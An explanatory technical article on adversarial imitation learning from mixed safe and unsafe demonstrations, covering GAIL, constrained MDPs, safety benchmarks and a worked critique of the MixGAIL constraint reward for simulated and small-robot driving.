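# Learning safe policies from mixed safe and unsafe demonstrations with adversarial imitation

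## Imitation learning, safety limits and mixed demonstrations

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recorded examples of someone doing it. In reinforcement learning, the program instead learns by trial and error, using a numerical reward that a designer supplies for good behaviour. That reward is often hard to write down. Most people can drive a car far more easily than they can express good driving as a formula, so demonstrations are often an easier way to teach robots, vehicles and animated characters.

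Adversarial imitation is one family of such methods. It trains the imitating program against a classifier, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish the program's behaviour from the demonstrator's. The program improves by making the two harder to tell apart. Because the approach copies well, it also copies any unwanted behaviour in the recordings. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) gives the example of a large log of human driving in which some drivers run red lights or come too close to other vehicles. A program that faithfully imitates the whole log will do the same, about as often as the drivers did.

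Researchers have changed the discriminator, the reward or the optimisation problem so that a program can learn from both safe and unsafe demonstrations while staying within a safety limit. Some newer methods keep the discriminator but drop adversarial training. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulated control tasks and small robots, even for methods motivated by driving on public roads.

### States, actions and policies

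The usual model of such a task is the Markov decision process. At each time step the learner is in a state $s$, takes an action $a$, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on $s$ and $a$. For a wheeled robot, the state might include its speed and distance readings, and the action might be its motor commands. Training produces a policy $\pi(a|s)$, which gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run of the task, and a demonstration is a recorded trajectory that serves as an example. Most of the theory also weights step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, to keep sums over infinitely many steps finite.

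Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to learn a policy from demonstrations. It treats each recorded state as an input and the recorded action as the right answer, and adjusts the policy to minimise the average of $-\log \pi(a|s)$ over the records. This is ordinary supervised learning and needs no access to the environment. Its weakness is that the records cover only the states the demonstrator visited. For example, records of a driver who never leaves the lane don't show how to get back into it. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) explains that a small mistake can carry the policy into an unfamiliar state, where it acts badly and drifts further from the recorded states.

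### The occupancy measure

A method that wants to avoid this drift has to compare whole patterns of behaviour instead of single decisions. The occupancy measure makes such a comparison possible. For a policy $\pi$ it is

$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=\Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_0=s,\,a_0=a)+\gamma\,\Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_1=s,\,a_1=a)+\gamma^2\,\Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_2=s,\,a_2=a)+\cdots,$$

where $\Pr_\pi$ stands for the probability under that policy. This is the expected number of times that the policy visits state $s$ and takes action $a$ there, with later visits discounted. The entries add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Multiplying them all by $1-\gamma$ gives a probability distribution over state-action pairs. Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026), in *DexDICE*, work with this normalised version under the name "stationary distribution", as is common in methods that learn from stored data alone.

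The occupancy measure lets us write expectations over long trajectories as sums. If $c(s,a)$ assigns a number to each state-action pair, the expected discounted total of $c$ over a run is $\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a)$. The occupancy measure also determines the policy. If the expected visits to a state split three to one between turning left and turning right, then the policy turns left there 75% of the time. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) builds on an older theorem that each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy. An occupancy measure is valid if its entries are non-negative and the visits to each state equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted arrivals. These conditions are linear, so a weighted average of two valid occupancy measures is also valid, which will help explain what happens when a policy imitates mixed data.

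### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Before generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the main alternative to cloning was inverse reinforcement learning. It looks for a cost function under which the demonstrator's behaviour is the best possible, and then runs reinforcement learning on that function to get a policy. Many such algorithms solve a reinforcement learning problem every time they adjust the cost function, which makes them very slow. Ho and Ermon worked out which policy comes out at the end of the two stages and proved that it solves a single problem,

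$$\min_\pi\; -H(\pi)+\psi^*(\rho_\pi-\rho_E).$$

Here $\rho_E$ is the demonstrator's occupancy measure, $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy (how random its choices are), and $\psi^*$ measures the gap between the two occupancy measures. The form of $\psi^*$ depends on the penalty $\psi$ placed on candidate cost functions. With no penalty, the policy must match the demonstrator's occupancy measure exactly. This is a problem in a large environment, because a finite set of demonstrations misses most of the state-action pairs and an exactly matching policy could never visit them.

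GAIL uses a penalty for which the gap becomes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. A classifier can estimate it. The resulting objective is

$$\min_\pi\max_D\;\;\sum_{s,a}\Big[\rho_\pi(s,a)\,\log D(s,a)+\rho_E(s,a)\,\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big)\Big]-\lambda H(\pi),$$

where $D$ is the discriminator, with outputs between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ sets how much the entropy counts. The inner maximisation trains $D$ to give high values to the learner's state-action pairs and low values to the demonstrator's. The outer minimisation changes the policy so that this gets harder.

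Now hold the policy fixed and look at a single pair $(s,a)$. Its contribution to the objective is $\rho_\pi\log D+\rho_E\log(1-D)$. Setting the derivative with respect to $D$ to zero gives $\rho_\pi/D=\rho_E/(1-D)$, and so the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(s,a)=\frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a)+\rho_E(s,a)},\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a)}=\frac{1-D^*(s,a)}{D^*(s,a)}.$$

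The right-hand form is useful because it turns the classifier's output into the density ratio, the factor by which one source visits a pair more often than the other. Training requires only a label for the source of each pair, so there is no need to estimate either density, which would be impractical for a robot with dozens of sensor readings. The calculation holds for any two sources of state-action pairs. If the training set contains more samples from one source than from the other, the ratio is off by a constant factor that is easy to divide out. In regions where one source has hardly any samples, the classifier is extrapolating and the ratio is unreliable.

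Substituting $D^*$ into the objective gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between $\rho_\pi$ and $\rho_E$, up to a constant and the entropy term. This divergence is smallest when $\rho_\pi=\rho_E$, where $D^*$ equals one half everywhere and the discriminator does no better than chance at separating the policy's samples from the expert's.

The policy's reward follows from the same formula. To lower the objective, the policy has to lower its expected total of $\log D$, so $\log D(s,a)$ acts as a cost on each step and $-\log D(s,a)$ as a reward. For the best discriminator,

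$$-\log D^*(s,a)=\log\!\left(1+\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a)}\right).$$

If the demonstrator visits a pair three times as often as the learner does, $D^*$ is 0.25 and the reward is about 1.39. If the learner visits it three times as often, $D^*$ is 0.75 and the reward falls to about 0.29. When the two visit it equally often, the reward is 0.69. The reward depends only on relative frequency, not on whether a step was wise. Because $D$ stays below 1, the reward is always positive, even for a collision.

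Training alternates between the two sides:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record its trajectories.
2. Adjust the discriminator by a gradient step, using those trajectories and the fixed demonstrations.
3. Take one reinforcement learning step on the policy, with $-\log D$ as the reward, and go back to the start.

For the policy step, Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation, which limits how far the policy can move in one update. This keeps noise in the estimated gradient from moving the policy far in the wrong direction. The limit also suits a reward that changes every round, because the discriminator has only seen the learner's recent behaviour and its scores mean little for a policy that behaves very differently.

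Published formulas for GAIL label the discriminator's classes in opposite ways, which causes confusion. In the original paper, $D$ is high for the learner. *Imitating Cost-Constrained Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning* (Shao, Varakantham and Cheng, 2024) keeps that convention and its reward of $-\log D$. Santana points out that most current software labels the demonstrator 1 and the learner 0, so the reward is $-\log(1-D)$. The two rewards are equal because one discriminator is 1 minus the other. Combining the reward from one convention with the labels from the other would train the policy to avoid the demonstrations.

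Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated physics tasks, from balancing a pole to running with a three-dimensional humanoid. Their demonstrators were policies trained by reinforcement learning on the true cost function. On the harder tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance. On the humanoid, it matched the demonstrator at every dataset size, while cloning never passed 60%. Cloning did better on one task, a simple reaching arm, where it needed fewer demonstrations. GAIL's drawback was that it needed about as many steps in the environment as the demonstrators had needed to learn from the true cost function.

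### Safety as a limit on expected cost

None of this mentions safety. The standard way to add it is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which attaches a cost $c(s,a)\ge 0$ to each step and sets a limit $b$ on the expected total:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le b.$$

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argued for making this the common formalism for safe exploration because it keeps the task and the safety requirement separate. Most of the work on mixed demonstrations has adopted it. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the release note for the same work, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine and sets it too low, the car earns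 more by driving recklessly. In the constrained version, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine, which is a Lagrange multiplier, until the car meets that rate.

The limit applies to the average cost across runs, so a policy can satisfy it and still produce an occasional run with a very high cost, if the other runs' costs are low enough. Ray and colleagues mention stricter variants, such as a cap on the probability of a high-cost run or on the average cost of the worst runs.

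An imitator has no reward to maximise, so it minimises the distance to the demonstrator's occupancy measure under the same limit. The constraint then takes a convenient form, because the expected cost is

$$J_c(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a),$$

which is linear in $\rho_\pi$. Blend two occupancy measures in the proportions $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, and the blend costs exactly $\alpha$ times the one total plus $1-\alpha$ times the other. The cost function itself can be as jagged as one likes. The linearity also belongs to the occupancy measure and does not carry over to the action probabilities, since changing what the policy does in one state changes which states it reaches afterwards.

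### Why a perfect imitator can break the limit

Take a pool of 100 demonstrations and leave discounting aside. Seventy trajectories have a total cost of 10 each, thirty have a total cost of 60, and the limit is 15. GAIL receives the pool as if it came from a single expert. Seo and colleagues make the same simplification for demonstrations from several people, and the linear conditions on occupancy measures justify it: the pool's occupancy measure is 0.7 times that of the safe runs plus 0.3 times that of the unsafe ones, and some single policy has exactly that occupancy measure. A perfect imitator finds this policy. Its expected cost is

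$$0.7\times 10+0.3\times 60=25,$$

two thirds above the limit.

Better training cannot help because training converges to 25, and more data will not help if the new recordings have the same mixture. At the optimum, the discriminator outputs one half for every state-action pair, so an unsafe step gets the same reward, 0.69, as a safe one. With these costs, an exact copy meets the limit only if at most a tenth of the trajectories in the pool are unsafe.

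The imitator matches how often the pool visits each state-action pair, and it has no memory of whether the current run is a safe or an unsafe one. Where safe and unsafe trajectories pass through the same states, it can switch from one style to the other mid-run. In the original pool, 70 of 100 runs were within the limit. The imitator might instead produce runs that nearly all have a cost of around 25, in which case hardly any would be within the limit.

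### Benchmarks, and the price of discarding unsafe data

Deleting the thirty unsafe trajectories and imitating the rest would give an expected cost of 10, but someone must first identify the unsafe ones, and in a large log usually nobody has. Deletion also discards a lot of good behaviour. Suppose that each run lasts 1,000 steps and that each unsafe step costs 1. An unsafe trajectory then contains 60 unsafe steps and 940 safe ones, so deleting all thirty removes 28,200 safe steps to get rid of 1,800 unsafe ones. The remaining seventy trajectories still contain 700 unsafe steps, because a trajectory counts as "safe" if its total cost is under the limit.

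Researchers measure this trade-off in a small group of shared simulators. Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues built at OpenAI, has 18 constrained environments in which one of three robots must reach a goal, press a button or push a box amid fragile vases, fixed pillars, moving objects and forbidden zones. The layout changes with every run, and by default an unsafe step has a cost of 1 and any other step a cost of 0. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the suite on a maintained physics engine, added robots, speed-limit tasks, camera input and settings with several agents, and compared 16 algorithms in 54 environments. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduced DSRL, the usual source for learning from stored data, which has more than 75,000 trajectories from 38 tasks in three simulators, including Safety-Gymnasium.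 DSRL divides the total cost by the limit, so a score above 1 means a violation, and it scales reward so that 0 and 1 are roughly the worst and best totals recorded for the task.

Liu and colleagues collected DSRL's trajectories from policies they trained under a range of cost limits, then removed near-duplicates. The demonstrators are therefore programs, and the files record the true cost of every step. Researchers who want mixed-safety data can hide those costs and give the learner whatever labels their method assumes. This makes experiments easy to control, but it also makes the labels cleaner than those a person would produce by watching recordings of traffic.

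Liu and colleagues ran behavioural cloning on each task twice, once on all the data and once on only the safe trajectories. On the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, cloning all the data gave an average reward of 0.46 and a cost of 3.03, about three times the limit. Cloning only the safe trajectories lowered the cost to 0.75 and the reward to 0.34. In MetaDrive, a driving simulator, the same filtering lowered the cost from 2.06 to 0.58 and the reward from 0.42 to 0.18. These results are for cloning, not GAIL, but they depend mainly on which trajectories are in the data, so an adversarial imitator trained on the same data faces the same trade-off.

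Results varied across tasks. In 7 of the 38 tasks, the policy cloned from all the data stayed under the limit. Filtering did not always work. On one of the circle-driving tasks, the policy cloned from safe runs still reached 3.38 times the limit, and on one MetaDrive task it was further over the limit than the policy cloned from all the data (3.25 times against 1.80). Compounding error is a plausible reason. A policy trained only on careful driving may not have learned how to recover from mistakes, and a smaller dataset makes mistakes more likely.

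Seo and colleagues found the same loss of performance on a physical robot. An operator steered a wheeled robot past two obstacles, sometimes slowly and carefully and sometimes fast. The policy cloned from the careful runs took an average of 36 seconds to reach the goal, compared with 16 or 17 for the methods that also learned from the fast runs. Each method had only ten trials, but a gap that large is unlikely to be noise.

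### What information comes with the demonstrations

If imitating every run is unsafe and imitating only the safe runs wastes data, the learner needs another way to tell which steps to copy. Methods differ most in what they assume about how it can do this, and that assumption often matters more than the choice of algorithm.

Shao and colleagues assume that sensors report a cost at every step, such as the battery drain of an electric vehicle, but that the cost limit is unknown. They contrast this with earlier work in which the learner knew both the costs and the limit, and with another line of research in which the reward is known and the constraints must be inferred from demonstrations. Burnwal and colleagues think step-by-step costs are often unrealistic, since no instrument measures the toxicity of a conversation or the risk in a surgical movement. Marking a whole trajectory as bad is comparatively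 easy, and accident reports and user complaints routinely supply such marks. Their method and *OSIL* (2026) both start from a few marked trajectories and a large unlabelled set. Seo and colleagues need two separate collections of demonstrations, one from people told to be careful and one from people told to be quick.

| What the learner receives | What it has to work out | Where the difficulty lies |
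|---|---|---|
| A cost for each step, with or without the limit | How to stay close to the demonstrations at a lower total cost | Someone must build a sensor or write a rule for the cost |
| Trajectories labelled as expert or unsafe | Which behaviour separates the two groups | Both groups need labels, and unsafe runs consist mostly of safe steps |
| A few unsafe trajectories and a large unlabelled set | Which of the unlabelled behaviour is safe | The unlabelled set contains unsafe runs too |
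| One safe set and one high-performing set | Behaviour that is both safe and effective | The two sets must overlap somewhere |
| Rewards, but no constraints | The constraint that the demonstrators were respecting | Many different constraints explain the same behaviour |

The 70/30 pool shows how much can depend on these assumptions. Shao and colleagues replace the unknown limit with a requirement that the learner's average safety cost not exceed the demonstrators' average. This is sensible when the demonstrators respect the limit, but the mixed pool's average is 25, so the faithful imitator meets the requirement and still exceeds the true limit of 15. Inferring a constraint from known rewards has a similar problem, because it treats the demonstrators' restraint as evidence of the constraint, and 30 of these 100 runs showed no restraint.

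The word "unsafe" also covers different kinds of demonstrations, which researchers call negative, bad, undesirable or non-preferred. Burnwal and colleagues define a non-preferred trajectory as one that earns a high return but violates the constraint. A fast lap that cuts the corners would be an example. A classifier can more easily distinguish a recording of a beginner crashing into a wall from good behaviour, because the two differ in nearly every respect.

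These differences make scores hard to compare across papers. A method that sees the true cost of each step should beat one that sees ten labelled trajectories, so a higher score is weak evidence that its algorithm is better. Seo and colleagues address this by giving the competing methods estimated labels instead of true rewards and costs. This makes the comparison fairer, although some of those methods then run on inputs they weren't designed for.

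### Two meanings of "offline"

GAIL learns from a fixed set of demonstrations and never asks the demonstrator for more, but it is not an offline method, because it runs its current policy in the environment in every round of training. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a related method that structures the discriminator so that a reusable reward function can be read from it, does the same. The policy performs poorly for much of training, and a limit on the cost of the finished policy does not prevent collisions before then. For this reason, Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the average cost per step over the whole of training. These collisions are harmless in a simulator, but Santana notes that so much trial and error can be dangerous on a physical machine.

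A fully offline method never interacts with the environment during training. It cannot use GAIL's discriminator in its original form, because that classifier compares demonstrations with fresh trajectories from the learner. It can still estimate density ratios between sets of stored data. Seo and colleagues estimate two such ratios, training one classifier to separate safe demonstrations from the unlabelled set and another to separate high-performing demonstrations from it. Their method belongs to the DICE family, which turns ratios of this kind into a weight for each stored state-action pair, so that the weighted data match the occupancy measure of the desired policy. The policy is then trained by behavioural cloning on the weighted data.

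This approach avoids damage during training, but its last step is again supervised copying, which is weak in states that the data do not cover. There is also no way to find out before deployment whether the policy keeps to the limit. Published results tend to make this second problem look smaller than it is. Liu and colleagues chose the settings of the algorithms in their benchmark by running the resulting policies in the simulator, to see each algorithm at its best, and they describe tuning without such access as an open research question. Results will probably be somewhat worse for someone who has only recordings and a real vehicle.

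## MixGAIL: using crash data to shape the discriminator's reward

MixGAIL, a method from Seoul National University, uses crash data to add a second term to the learner's reward. GAIL does not use such data, and a good driver's demonstrations contain few dangerous states. Failures are often easier to record than skilled behavior. A half-trained policy in a simulator crashes repeatedly, and the crashes are easy to label because each run ends at a wall.

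### Earlier uses of failed and imperfect demonstrations

In 2016, Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, added failed runs to inverse reinforcement learning. Their reward is a weighted sum of features, such as a robot's position relative to a person. The weight on each feature has two parts. The first moves by gradient steps until the policy shows as much of the feature as the successful runs do. The second comes from a formula,

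$$w^F_k=\frac{\mu^\pi_k-\mu^F_k}{\lambda},$$

where $\mu^\pi_k$ is the policy's average total of feature $k$ and $\mu^F_k$ is the average in the failed runs. If the policy already shows more of a feature than the failures did, the weight is positive and pushes it further in that direction. Where failures and successes look alike, the difference is small and so is the push, so a run that went wrong in only one respect does little damage to the rest. Training starts with a large $\lambda$, which makes the failures almost irrelevant, and then lowers it.

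In one test by Shiarlis and colleagues, an expert steered a telepresence robot towards a person 47 times while avoiding a bystander. The 59 failures were simulated for safety. The researchers learned one reward function from the successes and another from the failures, then treated both as the true rewards in further simulations. Their method clearly beat ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on the reward learned from the successes, but the two methods did about equally well on the reward learned from the failures, so good examples alone had already taught the robot to avoid most of the bad behaviour. The method also has to plan over every state, of which there were 837,808 in this test, so it can't be used on most robots with continuous sensor readings.

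*Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping* (Pham, De Magistris and colleagues, 2018) uses failures to restrict the learner's actions. A network takes in the state and outputs a few linear inequalities that the action must satisfy. Training adjusts the inequalities until good actions satisfy all of them and each bad action breaks at least one. Before the learner acts, a small optimisation step replaces its chosen action with the nearest permitted one.

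In a maze test, Pham and colleagues collected 7,228 good state-action pairs from one person's 500 runs. They made 15,994 bad pairs by sampling moves that ended in failure and by reversing the person's path. Reinforcement learning with the learned constraints started at a higher reward and reached a higher one than without them. However, reversing a path mostly produces steps away from the goal, which are unhelpful but not dangerous. The full algorithm, CERES, finds its own examples by training a second policy to recover from doubtful states. Both versions need a task reward, which an imitator does not have.

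Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, kept GAIL and weighted the demonstrations. A labeller gives a state-action pair $x$ a confidence score $r(x)$, the probability that it came from an optimal policy and not from one of the worse policies in the pool. If $p$ is the pool's normalised occupancy measure and $\kappa$ is the optimal policy's share of the pool, Bayes' rule gives

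$$p_{\text{opt}}(x)=\frac{r(x)\,p(x)}{\kappa}.$$

2IWIL trains a classifier to fill in missing scores, then runs GAIL with each pair weighted by $r(x)/\kappa$. IC-GAIL leaves the pool unchanged and adds non-optimal pairs to the learner's own samples, so the mixture matches the pool only when the learner matches the optimal policy.

Wu and colleagues tested both methods on simulated robots, using a pool of demonstrations that was one third optimal and had scores on 20% of the pairs. Both came close to the optimal policy on most tasks and far outperformed GAIL trained on the whole pool. The scores came from a classifier instead of human labellers. Wu and colleagues also added random noise to the scores on one task, and it did little harm.

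Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) object in *PN-GAIL* that frequent bad pairs can outweigh rare good ones. For example, a pair scored 0.2 that appears five times has a total weight of 1.0, while a pair scored 0.8 that appears once has a weight of 0.8. If the scores are true probabilities, this weighting is correct, because the optimal policy does visit the first pair more often. The objection matters when people treat the score as a quality rating from 0 to 1, as they may well do.

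All these scores concern optimality. A labeller could score safety instead. If those scores were accurate, 2IWIL would effectively discard the unsafe runs in the earlier 70/30 pool and imitate only the safe ones.

### The constraint reward

Lee, Kim and colleagues, in *MixGAIL* (2020), ask for simpler labels. They start with a set of expert demonstrations and a set of negative ones, in which the car crashes or skids. Their formula comes from an image generator that users steer by picking one picture and rejecting another. For any state $s$, let $d_E$ be the root-mean-square distance from $s$ to all the stored expert states, and $d_N$ the same for the negative states. The constraint reward is

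$$\mathrm{CoR}(s)=\frac{(1+d_E/\alpha)^{-(\alpha+1)/2}}{(1+d_E/\alpha)^{-(\alpha+1)/2}+(1+d_N/\alpha)^{-(\alpha+1)/2}}.$$

It lies between 0 and 1 and exceeds one half when $s$ is closer to the expert set. The constant $\alpha$ controls its sharpness. At $\alpha=1$ the exponents are $-1$ and the formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{CoR}(s)=\frac{1+d_N}{2+d_E+d_N}.$$

A state at distance 1 from the expert set and 3 from the negative set therefore scores $4/6$, or about 0.67, and a state with those distances swapped scores about 0.33. Even an extremely large $\alpha$ would raise the first score only to 0.73, which may help explain why Lee and colleagues found that $\alpha$ made no real difference.

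The learner's reward adds this score to GAIL's usual one:

$$r(s,a)=-\log D(s,a)+\eta\,\mathrm{CoR}(s).$$

If $\eta=1$ and the discriminator assigns equal probability to both classes ($D=0.5$), the two states above earn 1.36 and 1.03. The state near the crashes earns a smaller bonus and no penalty. The bonus also ignores the action, so braking and accelerating in the same state earn the same bonus at that step, though they lead to different states. The learner can still learn something about speed, because a racing car's speed is part of its state.

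The extra term should help most at the start of training. Lee and colleagues describe a learner that reaches a corner for the first time without slowing down. The discriminator has no samples of the learner in that corner, so it may not give it a low reward. But the negative set already contains cars that hit the wall at corners, so the extra term is low there from the first visit.

$\mathrm{CoR}$ does not depend on $D$, so the discriminator's update is the same as in GAIL and does not use the negative data. Lee and colleagues also prove that the new min-max problem has a unique solution. The expected total of $\mathrm{CoR}$ is linear in the occupancy measure, just like an expected cost, so adding it preserves the convexity that GAIL's argument needs. The unique solution need not match the expert's behaviour.

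### Two value networks and a shrinking bonus

The policy update relies on a value function, which estimates the total future reward from each state. MixGAIL trains one network, $V_D$, to predict future discriminator rewards and another, $V_C$, to predict future constraint rewards, and combines them as $V=V_D+\eta V_C$. Because the networks are separate, changing $\eta$ doesn't change the values either one is learning to predict, whereas it would change the targets of a single network trained on the combined reward.

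Lee and colleagues lower $\eta$ during training because they expect the discriminator to become accurate and the bonus to start interfering with it. One rule shrinks $\eta$ by a fixed factor at every training step. The other shrinks it only after a step in which $V_D$ at the starting state rose by more than $V_C$ did. In both versions the negative data matter less as training goes on, whereas Shiarlis and colleagues made failures matter more.

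### Results on a simulated track and a small car

The main test used TORCS, a racing simulator. The policy controlled steering, throttle and brake, and received 29 readings, including speed, distances to the track edges and wheel rotation. The expert was a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and an under-trained policy of the same kind supplied the crashes and skids. GAIL received 48,798 expert pairs. MixGAIL received almost the same total, with 24,588 expert pairs and 24,339 negative ones. Lee and colleagues ran each method with nine random seeds and counted the steps until the policy reached 95% of the expert's performance.

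| Method | Steps to 95% of expert performance | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 3.66 million | 0.995 | 0.989 |
| MixGAIL, shrinking $\eta$ | 2.65 million | 1.029 | 1.015 |
| MixGAIL, constant $\eta$ | 3.38 million | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| Gradient-based variant | 2.78 million | 0.991 | 0.975 |

MixGAIL with a shrinking $\eta$ used half as much expert data as GAIL and needed about 28% fewer steps. With a constant $\eta$, it learned faster at first, but then progressed unevenly and lost most of its lead. Final scores differed by only a few hundredths.

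The gradient-based variant puts the negative data into the discriminator. It subtracts $\eta$ times a second GAIL objective, in which the negative demonstrations take the expert's place, so that the policy moves away from them. Lee and colleagues report that it fails to converge well when $\eta$ starts too high, and they blame state-action pairs that occur in both sets and pull the discriminator in opposite directions. The formula suggests another cause. For a single pair, the discriminator maximises

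$$(1-\eta)\,\rho_\pi\log D+(\rho_E-\eta\rho_N)\log(1-D),$$

where $\rho_N$ is the occupancy measure of the negative runs. Wherever $\eta\rho_N$ exceeds $\rho_E$, the second term grows without limit as $D$ approaches 1, and the objective has no maximum. This happens in every state that only the crashing cars visit, even with a small $\eta$. PN-GAIL avoids the problem by grouping non-optimal pairs with the learner's samples, where they add to the first term and subtract nothing from the second. Another option is to train a separate discriminator on the bad runs.

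The speed advantage over the gradient-based variant is only 130,000 steps, which is too small to mean much, since GAIL's own result differed by about 260,000 steps between this experiment and a second one with five seeds. The second experiment varied the share of negative pairs. With 20%, 30% and 50%, MixGAIL needed 2.76, 2.75 and 2.75 million steps, compared with 3.40 million for GAIL. Lee and colleagues conclude that results improve as the split approaches half and half. The final scores do rise (0.993, 1.005 and 1.023), but the learning time barely changes, so a modest number of crashes seems to be enough to speed up learning.

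The second test used a radio-controlled car on a track with temporary walls. The car had 20 laser distance readings, and the policy controlled only the steering. Both methods started from a policy trained by behavioural cloning. GAIL then received 4,510 pairs of human driving, and MixGAIL received 2,255 of those plus 2,255 from an under-trained GAIL policy that hit the walls. A run ended at the first collision or at the end of the track, and the score was the distance covered. Averaged over four trials, MixGAIL finished at 0.97 of the expert's score and GAIL at 0.80. MixGAIL passed 95% of the expert's score after 72,816 steps, and GAIL never did. The gap is larger than on the simulated track, and the score is closer to a measure of safety because runs that ended early ended in a collision, but four trials on one track are still limited evidence.

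Neither experiment shows that the crash data caused the improvement. $\mathrm{CoR}$ also rewards closeness to the expert's states, and a bonus based on that alone might have sped up learning. $\mathrm{CoR}$ is always positive, so a car that stays on the track longer collects more of it, as it would with any positive constant bonus. Lee and colleagues did not compare MixGAIL with a bonus based only on expert distance or with a constant bonus, though either comparison would have been easy to run in the simulator.

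### Whether the bonus changes the best policy

Adding a reward to speed up learning is called reward shaping, and it can produce unwanted behaviour. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and earns 100 at its goal. If a designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction, the bicycle can now gain points by riding in circles. Randløv and Alstrøm saw this in 1998, when their simulated bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

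Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in the paper of the same name, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer assigns a potential $\Phi(s)$ to each state and adds

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over a whole run, the discounted additions are

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big]+\gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big]+\gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\big]+\cdots=-\Phi(s_0).$$

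Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel. Only the starting state's potential remains, which the policy can't affect. Every policy's total therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. In the bicycle example, riding out and back would earn no net shaping reward.

$\mathrm{CoR}$ does not have this form. The learner receives it for being in a state, and nothing is subtracted when it leaves, so circling through states that score 0.6 adds 0.6 to the reward at every step. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other form of added reward may change which policy is optimal. Their proof shows that this can happen in some environment, but not that the bonus changed the optimal policy in TORCS.

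Adding the $\mathrm{CoR}$ term can change GAIL's solution. Suppose the expert goes left at a fork half the time, and each run ends one step later. The left branch has a $\mathrm{CoR}$ of 2/3 and the right branch 1/3. If we ignore the entropy term, plain GAIL settles on an even split, while training with $\eta=1$ settles where the learner goes left about 66% of the time. The best discriminator then outputs 0.57 on the left and 0.41 on the right, which gives both branches the same total reward of 1.23.

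This shift is desirable if the right branch leads past the places where cars crashed, and it is the only way the crash data can make the finished policy safer than the expert. As $\eta$ decays towards zero, the split returns to 50%, so the safety signal disappears along with the bias. MixGAIL then becomes ordinary GAIL, which can be safe only if the expert set is safe. If MixGAIL were trained with the 70/30 pool as its expert set, it would end up over the limit just as GAIL does, whatever the negative set contained.

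Rewriting $\mathrm{CoR}$ as a potential would not place a lasting restriction on the policy. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003), Wiewiora proved that shaping with a potential is equivalent to changing the learner's initial estimates of how good each action is. Good initial estimates can save a lot of exploration, which may be all MixGAIL needs if the aim is speed. A lasting restriction requires a term that changes the optimum and stays in force.

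### What an average distance leaves out

The mean squared distance from $s$ to a set of points equals the squared distance from $s$ to their centre plus the points' average squared distance from that centre. $\mathrm{CoR}$ therefore depends only on the centre and spread of each set, so all 24,339 negative pairs affect it only through one average state and one number. A program can compute both centres and spreads once before training. This removes the limitation, named by Lee and colleagues, that $\mathrm{CoR}$ takes more time and memory to compute as the dataset grows.

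Compressing the data this far also loses information about where the danger is. Suppose the state is a car's sideways position between walls at $-1$ and $+1$, and $\alpha=1$. The expert always drives in the middle, and half the recorded crashes are at each wall, so the average crash position is also the middle. At either wall, $d_E$ is 1 and $d_N$ is about 1.41, so a car hitting the wall counts as closer to the expert than to the crashes and scores 0.55.

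In that case the middle of the road still scores higher, at 0.67. With less symmetrical data, a crash can score higher than a safe position. If nine tenths of the crashes are at the left wall, and the expert drives at $+0.5$ three quarters of the time and at $-0.5$ otherwise, hitting the right wall scores 0.61, while the expert's own position at $-0.5$ scores 0.47. Using the distance to the nearest stored crash would avoid this mistake, though it would take longer to compute. Another option is a trained classifier. Wu and Cao (2025), in *On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification*, train a discriminator to measure how much the learner's behaviour differs from past failures, and use the result as a reward in tasks where the original reward is rare.

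### Learning speed and safety

Lee and colleagues suggest that the bonus keeps the car out of unsafe regions during training, citing the smaller variation between MixGAIL's runs on the real car. They did not count collisions during or after training. The TORCS score is the simulator's own racing reward, which combines progress and safety in a single number. A policy that reaches 95% of the expert's score in fewer steps has probably crashed less during training, but it could have crashed more often per step.

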